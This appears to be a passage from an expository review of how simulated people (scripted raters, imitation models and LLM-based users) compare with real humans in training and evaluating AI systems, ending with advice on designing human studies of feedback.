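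Agents trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents learned to expect a partner who played as they did. In a competitive game, an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent, but in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one kitchen in the cooperative game, an agent used only the top pot and waited for a soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one.

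Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with a model that imitated people. They recorded about 16 games between human players in each kitchen, then used half the recordings to build the imitation model for training and the other half to build a separate model that played the human in tests. This is less circular than using one model for both, but both models imitated people from the same group, playing with other people.

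In the simulated tests, the agent trained with the imitation model did far better than the others. Sixty people recruited online then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, so it still came out ahead overall, but by less than in simulation.

Carroll and colleagues think the lead shrank because people adapt. In the most cramped kitchen, some agents kept to one route even when a person was in the way, and people learned to move. The imitation model couldn't learn during a game, so its partner's bad habits kept lowering the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) cites this kind of adaptation as the reason for testing Overcooked agents with 25 people.

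People can also have preferences that the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who prefers to cook with tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of simulated partners ignored this preference and added onions, which made mixed soups worth no points. Every partner in the pool had played for points, so the agent had never trained with one that had other preferences.

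Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) tested more directly which kind of simulated person is realistic. They trained an assistant to help a player build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant needed a simulated player to practise with, so they built eight and checked how well each predicted the actions of real players.

Two of the eight models chose actions to maximise reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model. Its average prediction penalty, calculated as when fitting a reward model, was 12.2 on players building alone. This is worse than guessing evenly among the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions, which would give about 9.9, assuming the usual natural logarithms. It also built too fast, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes when real players finished 25%. A model that only imitated recorded players had a penalty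 of 1.9 but built too slowly, finishing 9% in the same time. The most realistic model combined imitation with planning, and it had a penalty of 2.0 and finished 26%. The imitation data came from only five people.

An assistant trained with the combined model cut the simulated player's building actions from 245 to 179, while a rival trained to copy a human expert's help cut them only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 participants each build a house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the rival and 4.0 for the human expert. As in the simulation, the new assistant helped and the rival made little difference.

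For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues propose having a language model play the user. In the Minecraft study, the experimenters gave participants a plan to build from, so everyone knew what success meant, an advantage most conversations lack.

### When scripted raters have predicted human results

Simulated feedback has predicted human results best when people were given the same goal as the program, in enough detail to apply it consistently. The Minecraft players had a plan to follow, and the participants who rated robot clips had a description of good and bad behaviour. Predictions were worse when people used their own standard, such as judging that a robot on its back is doing badly however close it is to the goal.

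Simulations have also been better at predicting which method wins than how large its lead will be. The agent trained with imitations of humans still won in Overcooked with real people, but its lead was smaller. In the maze tasks, the best reward model's lead was larger with people than with the scripted rater. A narrow win in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a method will win with people, because changes of this size could reverse the result.

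A wide margin in simulation doesn't help if the simulation leaves out something that matters. Merker and colleagues' scripted person paid perfect attention, so their simulation didn't capture the value of explanations. Similarly, testing with an imitation model that cannot learn will underestimate an agent whose habits people can get used to.

Simulations that draw on human data have predicted behaviour better than those that assume people maximise reward, at least in Minecraft. But Carroll and colleagues' imitation model was poor in two of the five kitchens, and the agent that trained with it did less well there.

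The stage of training also matters for a single learner. Metcalf and colleagues found that scripted and human feedback gave similar results while new feedback kept arriving, but different results when the policy continued training without it. A researcher who wants to know how good the finished policy will be therefore needs people most at the end of training, when the scripted score is also least able to show whether people would be happy with the policy.

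## Language models as simulated raters and users

A scripted rater computes its answers from a reward function, but nobody has written a reward function that measures how good a cover letter is or how helpful a conversation is. Researchers who work on chat assistants therefore often use LLM simulators, which are large language models that play the part of a person. An LLM simulator can act as a rater, judging responses, or as a user, writing the person's side of a conversation with an assistant during training or testing.

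An LLM simulator also contains a model of human behaviour, but it is harder to inspect than the Boltzmann formula. The simulator's behaviour comes partly from the text it was trained on, partly from later training that made it polite and helpful, and partly from the instructions in its prompt. It has no explicit parameter like β, so the only way to find out how it models people is to compare its responses with those of real people.

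A simulated rater usually needs only a prompt containing guidelines for a good response, a few examples and the responses to compare. Simulated users vary more in design. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares the common designs. In the simplest, role-play, the model is given a goal, such as making a text more concise, and told to act as a human user who doesn't give too much detail. Researchers can make this more realistic by taking the opening message from a real conversation, or by adding a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.

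Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the model as well as its instructions. Researchers continue training the model on messages that real people sent to chatbots, until it is good at predicting what a user would write next.

### AlpacaFarm and the simulated rater

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential attempt to replace human raters with language models so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply. Its simulated raters cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers.

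AlpacaFarm uses 13 simulated raters, which vary in the language model, the prompt format and the examples in the prompt, to imitate a crowd of people with different opinions. For training, it also flips 25% of their answers at random. Without the flips, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker, so by this measure the simulation was about as good as another person.

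Agreement with crowdworkers poorly predicted how a simulated rater would affect training. With human feedback, optimising harder against the reward model improved the responses up to a point and then made them worse, because the reward model was only an imperfect estimate of what people liked. The 13 simulated raters with random flips reproduced this decline. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the crowdworkers about as well as those raters did but did not reproduce the decline, so a researcher using it would have thought that further optimisation was safe.

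Dubois and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from consistency. They measured how often a fourth answer differed from the majority of three others. It did so 35% of the time for crowdworkers, 43% for the simulated raters with flips, and only 10% for the single prompt. In this case, even random flips reproduced one effect of human disagreement.

The main test was whether training methods would rank in the same order with simulated raters as with people. The team trained models on simulated comparisons and had simulated raters judge the results, then repeated the process with crowdworkers providing both the comparisons and the judgements. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

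That figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes ready-made models, such as GPT-4 and a version of LLaMA not trained to follow instructions, which differed so much in quality that almost any judge would have ordered them correctly. Without them, the correlation is 0.94 across six models, two of which had learned only from demonstrations. The simulated and human rankings put the other four, which used comparisons, in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in 24. Dubois and colleagues also left two methods out of the human test because they had done badly in simulation, so nobody knows whether people would have ranked them higher.

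A correct ranking of methods also doesn't mean that the simulated feedback trains a good model. Dubois and colleagues checked this by having crowdworkers compare several models' responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The three that learned from comparisons all used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm:

| What the model learned from | Win rate with crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Comparisons by crowdworkers | 55% |
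| Comparisons by a single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Demonstrations only (the starting point) | 44% |
| Comparisons by 13 simulated raters, with flips | 43% |

The simulated raters designed to behave most like a crowd produced a model no better than the starting point. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a faithful simulator and a useful one. Noise cannot fully explain the result, because the crowdworkers were also noisy and their feedback produced the best model. That model may have had an advantage in this test, since workers from the same small pool supplied its training comparisons and judged the results.

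Dubois and colleagues chose their crowdworkers from 34 applicants, keeping the 16 who agreed with them on more than 70% of the test questions. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters preferred longer responses, so some of the agreement between them may come from a shared bias. Because each rater saw one instruction and two finished responses, the study doesn't show what happens when a person has to explain what they want over several messages.

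### People in place of the simulated customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users in conversation. It used τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, assistants that can look up and change records as well as talk. Each task gives a simulated customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database and company policies.

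Researchers recruited 451 people to take the simulated customer's place on 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran 31 LLM simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. To compare them, they created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores and runs from 0 to 100.

Four of the scores cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer expresses doubt or asks for clarification, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each one combines several simple counts. If the simulator's value on a count is M and the human value is H, the score for that count is

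100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of the messages from GPT-4o contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. The score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. For messages of three words or fewer, the rates were 1.0% and 29.0%, which gives a score of about 7.

For the fifth score, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, measured the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The sixth compares the survey ratings that simulators and people gave the same conversations.

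The three groups of participants didn't behave identically, so people scored only 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8B, a smaller model fine-tuned on real users' messages, scored 62.0.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
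| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.0** |

Communication style accounts for more than 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. This makes the overall score hard to interpret, because style includes details that may not affect an agent's performance, such as how often customers' messages contain dashes. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports a small example in which style mattered little. Its agent finds and moves objects and can ask its user for clarification. A real user's answers averaged 4.3 words and a simulated user's averaged 30.2, but the agent succeeded on 27 of 50 tasks with the real user and 29 with the simulated one.

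Differences in how customers share information are more likely to affect a test. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The GPT-4o simulator gave its details in full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, and finished in three messages. The person typed a name and postcode, supplied further details only when the agent asked, and took eight messages. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones and found a similar pattern. In three of four planning tasks, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work through the problem step by step.

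Simulated customers were also more forgiving. When the agent made a mistake, people became blunt or repeated themselves, whereas simulators often apologised and suggested something else to try. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators' ratings were also too favourable, at least about the experience of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues closely examined GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task. One possible reason for the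 difference is that GPT-5.1 was judging a transcript, while the participants had spent their own time answering the agent's questions.

τ-bench's automatic check, which looks only at whether the database ends up in the right state, didn't match people's judgements either. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. It would be a mistake to assume that the participants were always right, because a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record.

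The participants were also playing a part, following an instruction with no real flight to catch or air purifier to return. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, whereas a real customer can lose interest or decide not to buy. Comparing simulated customers with role-players would miss much of this difference.

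Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out participants who had played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one author considered acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject people who were careless or unclear, the remaining participants would resemble simulators more than ordinary customers do, and the true gap between simulators and customers would be larger than the measured one.

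The participants all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 τ-bench tasks and likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

### Simulated patients and real ones

An agent that does somewhat better with simulated customers than with real ones may still be good. The gap is more worrying in a test of whether a system is safe. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK.

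Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, written as though it were happening to them. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The study used ten scenarios and collected 600 responses from each group.

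When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was significantly better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing care, so the chatbots hadn't helped.

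Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with LLM simulators and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. Because 60.7% is well below the 94.9% the chatbots achieved alone, the simulation did show that a chatbot's knowledge can get lost in conversation, but it greatly underestimated how much would be lost with real people.

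The simulated patients were also little help in predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When they were 10 percentage points better at choosing care in one scenario than in another, real participants were only about 2 to 3 points better. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right level of care or none did.

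These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only ten scenarios. Bean and colleagues also tested only one way of prompting a simulated patient, and added this part of the study after registering their plan. A different simulator might have done better, but the gap is so large that a developer could not safely assume it would.

The transcripts suggest that people struggled partly because they left out information the chatbot needed, which happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. They had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, most of them wrong, without the knowledge to tell which were right.

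That last difficulty may be particularly hard to simulate. The prompt described the simulated patient as having no medical knowledge, but a language model trained on medical textbooks still has that knowledge and may use it to recognise a good suggestion. Adding spelling mistakes or impatience would make its messages look more human but would not remove that knowledge.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the chatbots in the study are now old. Newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing symptoms, but tests with simulated patients of this sort could not reliably show whether they are.

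### Judging a simulator by the assistant it trains

No simulator will match people in every respect, so it would help to know which differences matter. To find out, Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same assistant against different simulated users, then asked people which copy was better. Carroll and colleagues used a similar approach for simulated partners in the game Overcooked.

Suh and colleagues trained every assistant from the same small language model. In each training conversation, the simulated user had a goal that the researchers had extracted from a real conversation, and the assistant received only what the simulated user wrote. Two other language models, which were given the goal, scored the finished conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant to earn higher scores. The researchers used the same scoring models and training algorithm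 for every assistant, and they built all the simulated users from one language model. The assistants' training therefore differed only in how the researchers had turned that model into a user.

In the human test, 283 participants each chose something to write, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. They talked to two assistants at once for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better response, and the conversation continued from it.

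| Assistants compared | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play user vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. trained with role-play user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Participants could not tell that training in simulated conversations with the role-play user had improved the assistant. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a clear improvement, though participants still preferred the assistant as it was before training about four times in ten.

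The simulated scores had looked much better. When the test used the role-play user, training with that same user raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7, so the two seemed equally good. But when the researchers tested both with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the role-play user scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. This is the same circularity problem that scripted raters have. An assistant can learn to do well with the simulator that trained it without becoming better for anyone else.

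The fine-tuned user might have had the same advantage with its own assistant, so Suh and colleagues built another from newer conversations not used in training. The scores were almost unchanged, at 73.0 and 82.8.

Suh and colleagues think that the role-play user was too predictable. Its assistant had little practice with people who leave things out or ask for something ambiguous, and it fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on. Making the role-play more realistic helped, but not enough. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and scored by language models, these were the win rates against the untrained assistant:

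| Simulated user in training | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Using a larger language model as the simulated user made no significant difference when the model role-played personas. With fine-tuning, roughly doubling the model's size raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A more capable model seems to write better messages, but this helps it imitate people only if it has learned what their messages are like.

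WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned user because its conversations come from WildChat, which also supplied the fine-tuning data, although no conversation appears in both. The human study doesn't have this problem, but its participants tested only the basic role-play, and the version with personas might have come closer to the fine-tuned user. The study also covered only writing tasks, and on WildBench the advantage of fine-tuning was largest for creative writing and not significant for mathematics or coding.

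Suh and colleagues replaced only one of the two people that an LLM simulator can stand in for. Language models still gave all the ratings during training. The 58.1% result shows that those ratings were good enough to produce an assistant that people preferred, but it doesn't show how much better the assistant would have been with ratings from people.

### Why a low-scoring simulator might still train well

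The results of Suh and colleagues seem to conflict with the User-Sim Index. In the index, Zhou and colleagues included four models fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like people, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on users' messages in WildChat, and Suh and colleagues trained their successful simulator the same way. Yet UserLM-8B scored 62.0, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size that was only prompted, scored 69.5.

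Neither team ran the other's test, so any explanation is an inference, but the most likely one is that the tasks differed. A simulated τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions and keep track of names, order numbers and limits on what it will accept. In the writing tasks, the simulated user had only a general goal. UserLM-8B learned from people asking a chatbot for help, and it sometimes took the wrong role and introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' low scores to their limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions.

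Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, which studied whether 24 simulators show the same range of behaviour as real users. The User-Sim Index can't fully measure this because it compares averages. If half of all customers are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that always writes medium-length messages could score well on message length.

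Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals. A language model described how the user behaved in every conversation. The team sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour, and compared the share of real users who fell into each group with the share of simulated users who did. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the shares are identical and rises as they grow further apart. To check the grouping, the team asked 15 people which of three descriptions came from a different group, and they were right 86.7% of the time.

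Two sets of real users differed from each other by only 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while the closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, rarely reproduced the short, commanding messages that many real users write, and it produced far more greetings and thanks than they did.

The fine-tuned models did well in this study. HumanLM-opinion had the lowest User-Sim Index of the four, at 46.9, but it matched the best commercial models on coding, at 0.247. UserLM-8B was the closest of all the simulators on writing, although Mehri and colleagues warn that it had trained on some of the same data. Either the different tasks or the different way of measuring could explain why these models look so much better in this study.

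The criteria may matter as much as the tasks. The User-Sim Index measures how closely simulated users resemble real ones, while Suh and colleagues measured what an assistant learned. A simulated user could get many details wrong and still be useful for training, as long as it was vague or awkward often enough for the assistant to learn to cope. *AlpacaFarm* shows that resemblance and usefulness can differ for raters too, although there the more realistic simulation trained the worse model. The contrast makes sense if noise has different effects in the two roles. A rater's mistakes go directly into the reward model, whereas a user's unclear messages are part of what the assistant has to learn to handle.

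*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of resemblance: whether simulated users lead to the same ranking of agents as real ones, whether they resemble real users as a group, and whether a simulation of one person stays true to what that person wanted. A simulator could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Rankings of simulators also depend on the index used. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces two small trained simulators that score about 75 for conversation on an index called SOUL, where the next best scores 61.7.

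Using several simulators is a partial safeguard. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a result is more credible when different simulators agree on it. But Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave alike, particularly those from the same model family, so their agreement may add little credibility. Mixing simulators that behave differently is more promising. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation brought the range of behaviour slightly closer to that of real users than using either model alone.

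Researchers could resolve the conflict by scoring the same simulators with both measures on the same tasks, training an assistant with each simulator, and checking which measure better predicts the assistant that people prefer. A measure that passed this test would be valuable because the method Suh and colleagues used requires a new human study whenever someone changes the simulator. Until such a measure exists, they suggest testing each assistant with simulated users that were not used to train it. In their experiment, this pointed to the same problem with the role-play user as the results from human participants did.

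## What an evaluation with real people requires

An experimenter who tests a system with a simulator knows the simulator's intended goal, because it is written in the program or prompt. Real participants have their own goals, which the experimenter cannot determine from their feedback alone. The experimenter has to address this problem before using a study with people to test a human model.

### Why feedback alone cannot reveal a goal

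Suppose a rater chooses A over B 73% of the time. One explanation is that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and the rater's β is 1. Another is that B's reward is 1 higher than A's and β is −1, so the rater tends to pick the worse option. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β(r(A) − r(B)), and the two minus signs cancel, so both explanations predict the same choices for this pair and every other pair, however many comparisons the rater makes. If the first explanation is true, a system that accepted the second would pursue what the rater wanted to avoid.

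Designers dismiss the second explanation because they assume that β is positive. This assumption is sensible, but it comes from what we already believe about people rather than from the comparisons.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem goes well beyond a minus sign. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is the rule that turns R into behaviour, biases included. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not identify R from that behaviour, because every reward function can produce it when combined with some planner. The planner could ignore the reward and follow a list of what the person does.

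The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do.
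- The person always picks the worst action and wants to avoid exactly what they do.

A realistic explanation would probably need a longer program, because it has to spell out every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if an observer found the realistic explanation, reversing both the planner and the reward would give another of about the same length, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help the observer identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is complex but don't prove it, and their results about length depend on a reasonable choice of programming language.

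They think an observer who adds a few "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about people that observation cannot supply, may be able to infer the rest. A positive β is one such assumption, but it still leaves ambiguities that matter in practice. In the B-Pref example, the two clips earn 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 over four steps. A rater who prefers the second clip might be trying to judge the total while remembering the end best, or might care more about how a clip ends. The click is the same in both cases, but the system should correct for the preference in the first and follow it in the second.

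A researcher can tell these cases apart only by learning the rater's goal from another source. For example, the experimenter could assign the goal by telling participants that each coin a character collects is worth a point, and paying them according to points. If their answers differ from what the assumed model predicts for that goal, the difference is evidence about how people give feedback.

The payment rule can change the feedback. Paying for each answer that picks the clip with more points gives participants a reason to report accurately. If their pay depends instead on how well the trained policy performs, they have a reason to teach, which may mean choosing the worse clip. An experimenter who wants to know whether people naturally report or teach should avoid rewarding either.

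Payment may not make people more careful either. Kaufmann and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on real human feedback, cite several studies in which performance bonuses did not improve label quality, and others in which higher wages increased the amount of work but not its quality. The payment here is meant to give participants a reason to adopt the stated goal. An assigned goal leaves out what participants would have wanted for themselves, so finding out whether people are happy with a system requires a second study in which they choose their own goals.

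### A design in seven steps

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raters give every moment of a clip equal weight or give more weight to the end. The study could proceed as follows:

1. State the assumption precisely. The first model is the Boltzmann model applied to total reward. The rival applies the same formula but halves the weight of each step going back from the end, as in the B-Pref example. The researcher should also decide in advance which numbers, such as β, to estimate from the data.

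2. Find questions on which the models disagree. If one clip earns 1 at all four steps and the other earns nothing, both models favour the first clip. With β = 1, they predict that 98% and 87% of raters will choose it. This pair is a poor test, because the first model would also predict 87% if β were about 0.47. For the two B-Pref clips, the first model predicts that 73% will choose the first clip and the rival predicts 35%. No positive β can bring the first model below 50%. A similar search for pairs could separate summed reward from regret.

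3. Fix or measure the goal. If the researcher assigns points, participants must be able to see when a clip earns them, or the study will confuse poor eyesight with poor addition. It shouldn't show them the totals. *Residual Reward Models* displayed each segment's total to help its volunteers with close pairs, which was reasonable for collecting labels but would give away the answer in a test of whether people add up rewards. Asking people what they care about is an alternative to assigning a goal, but their replies are also feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

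4. Assign participants to conditions at random. Using separate groups prevents experience in one condition from affecting another. Having everyone try every condition takes fewer people, but the order has to vary. Among the studies that Sperrle and colleagues reviewed, one on trust in a biomedical analysis tool used separate groups, while one on searching cancer images had every participant use both systems in a balanced order.

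5. Check that participants understand the task. A short quiz can ask how many points a coin earns. It shouldn't ask which of two clips is better and reject anyone who doesn't choose the higher total, because that would remove the people who break the assumption.

6. Compare predictions on unseen answers. The researcher estimates each model's free numbers from some of the answers and predicts the rest, using the same penalty as in reward-model training. This matters because a more flexible model nearly always fits the answers it has already seen better. If the model is supposed to work for strangers, the researcher should hold back all the answers from some participants. Repeating a few questions shows how accurate any model could be. If people pick their favoured option nine times in ten, independently each time, they will agree with their own earlier answer 82% of the time, and no model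 can predict more than 90% of their choices.

7. Train a policy with each model and have new people judge the results. A human model that predicts answers slightly better may still produce the same policy. Sperrle and colleagues describe a series of studies on topic models, which sort documents by theme, that used two stages like these. Experts refined the models, and then other people rated the refined and original versions without knowing which was which. New judges have no effort invested in the outcome. If the system is meant to suit one particular person, that person has to judge it as well.

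The sixth step depends on the third because, if the goal is unknown, a model with the right goal and a model with the opposite goal can predict unseen answers equally well.

### What to measure

Along with each answer, researchers should record the options the person saw, their position on the screen, their order in the session and the time the answer took. Later checks for bias depend on these details.

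The most useful way to judge the quality of a trained system is to compare it with what people would otherwise do. Boukhelifa and colleagues describe a test of ReGroup, a tool that learns which contacts a person wants to add to a group on a social network. Twelve participants built groups both with the tool and by hand. Working by hand was fine for small groups, while the tool helped with larger and more varied ones. If the test had included only large groups, the tool would have looked useful for everyone.

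Researchers often compare methods by how many answers they need, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider unfair because some questions are harder than others. For example, a method that needs 60 ratings at 15 seconds each would take 15 minutes, while one that needs 200 comparisons at four seconds each would take about 13. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a study in which people could show the strength of a preference with a slider. Participants found the slider slightly harder to use than choosing an option, but the system learned significantly more from it.

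Time is only a rough guide to effort. Someone who speeds up during a session may have become skilled or stopped paying attention, so it helps to ask participants about effort too. One option is the NASA Task Load Index, the workload questionnaire used in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Boukhelifa and colleagues found that evaluators had also asked about satisfaction, confidence and distraction, among other things.

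People can wrongly believe that they understand a system. In a crowdsourced study that Sperrle and colleagues describe, some participants thought a model was learning from their feedback, although the set-up made this impossible. A better test of understanding is to ask people to predict what the system will do in a new situation, then check whether they are right.

In the same study, participants trusted a poor model more if they could give it feedback, even though it could not learn from that feedback. A high trust rating is therefore not necessarily a good result. An evaluation needs to measure whether people rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so it has to include some cases where the system makes mistakes.

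### What to vary

Results from one kind of participant or interface may not apply to another. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists six influences on the quality of feedback. Researchers can directly vary the type of feedback, the task and the stage of training. The other three, personality, knowledge and mental demand, are harder to isolate. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, for example, and a group of robotics engineers will differ from novices in more than their knowledge of robots. Session length is easier to isolate because researchers can randomly assign people to a 20-minute or 60-minute session.

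Interface problems can also make a comparison hard to interpret. Boukhelifa and colleagues mention a study of data cleaning in which people made fewer errors when the system inferred feedback from their corrections than when they gave it explicitly. The researchers could not easily tell whether the difference came from the type of feedback or from usability problems in the feedback interface.

RLHF-Blender is a configurable interface that can reduce this problem. Participants watch recordings of an agent and can rate them with a slider, rank them by dragging, correct an action, demonstrate the task, or mark important features. The software stores every kind of feedback in a common format and can log what participants do. Researchers can change which kinds of feedback are available while showing every participant the same recordings.

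The developers recommend using prerecorded behaviour from agents with different levels of skill. The policy then doesn't change in response to the participants, which makes the experiment easier to control but leaves out part of the experience. For example, they cite an earlier robot study with 20 participants, in which people could become frustrated when the robot ignored their feedback.

To plan a comparison between types of feedback, it helps to know exactly how the types differ. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and arrived at nine dimensions:

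| Dimension | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What is the person trying to do? | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or nothing in particular |
| Expression | Can the system use the feedback directly? | Explicit, such as a button, or implicit, such as a gesture |
| Engagement | Who starts the exchange? | The person (proactive) or the system (reactive) |
| Target relation | Does the feedback compare behaviours? | Absolute or relative |
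| Content level | What is it about? | A particular behaviour, a feature, or the context |
| Target actuality | Did the person see the behaviour? | Observed or hypothetical |
| Temporal granularity | How much behaviour does it cover? | One step, a segment, an episode, or behaviour in general |
| Choice set size | How many answers are possible? | Two, several, or infinitely many |
| Exclusivity | Is it the only source of reward information? | Single or mixed |

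Suppose a researcher compares five-star ratings of single responses with choices between two responses. The two methods differ in both the target relation and the number of possible answers, so either could explain a difference in the results. Replacing the stars with a thumbs up or down would leave only the target relation different.

An evaluation can easily overlook how engaged people are when they give feedback. People using a chat assistant can usually ignore its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so Metz and colleagues suggest that a click there may indicate a very strong reaction. The same click in a paid study, where participants must rate every response, might express only a mild preference. A human model fitted to clicks from one setting could therefore misjudge the strength of preferences in the other.

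### Designing around bias and fatigue

Some patterns in people's answers come from the way a study is run. Kaufmann and colleagues collect many examples from survey research, and most have practical remedies.

Satisficing means giving a quick, acceptable answer instead of thinking carefully. Its most obvious form is straightlining, where someone picks the same option every time. If the new method's clip always appears on the left, a participant who only clicks left will seem to prefer the new method. Putting the clips in random positions turns this bias into noise, but the noise still affects the human model. Suppose 90% of participants choose the better clip 80% of the time and the rest always click left. The overall rate falls to 77%, and fitting one β to everybody would give an estimate about 13% too low for the careful participants. Showing a few pairs again with the positions swapped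 helps identify participants who always click the same side.

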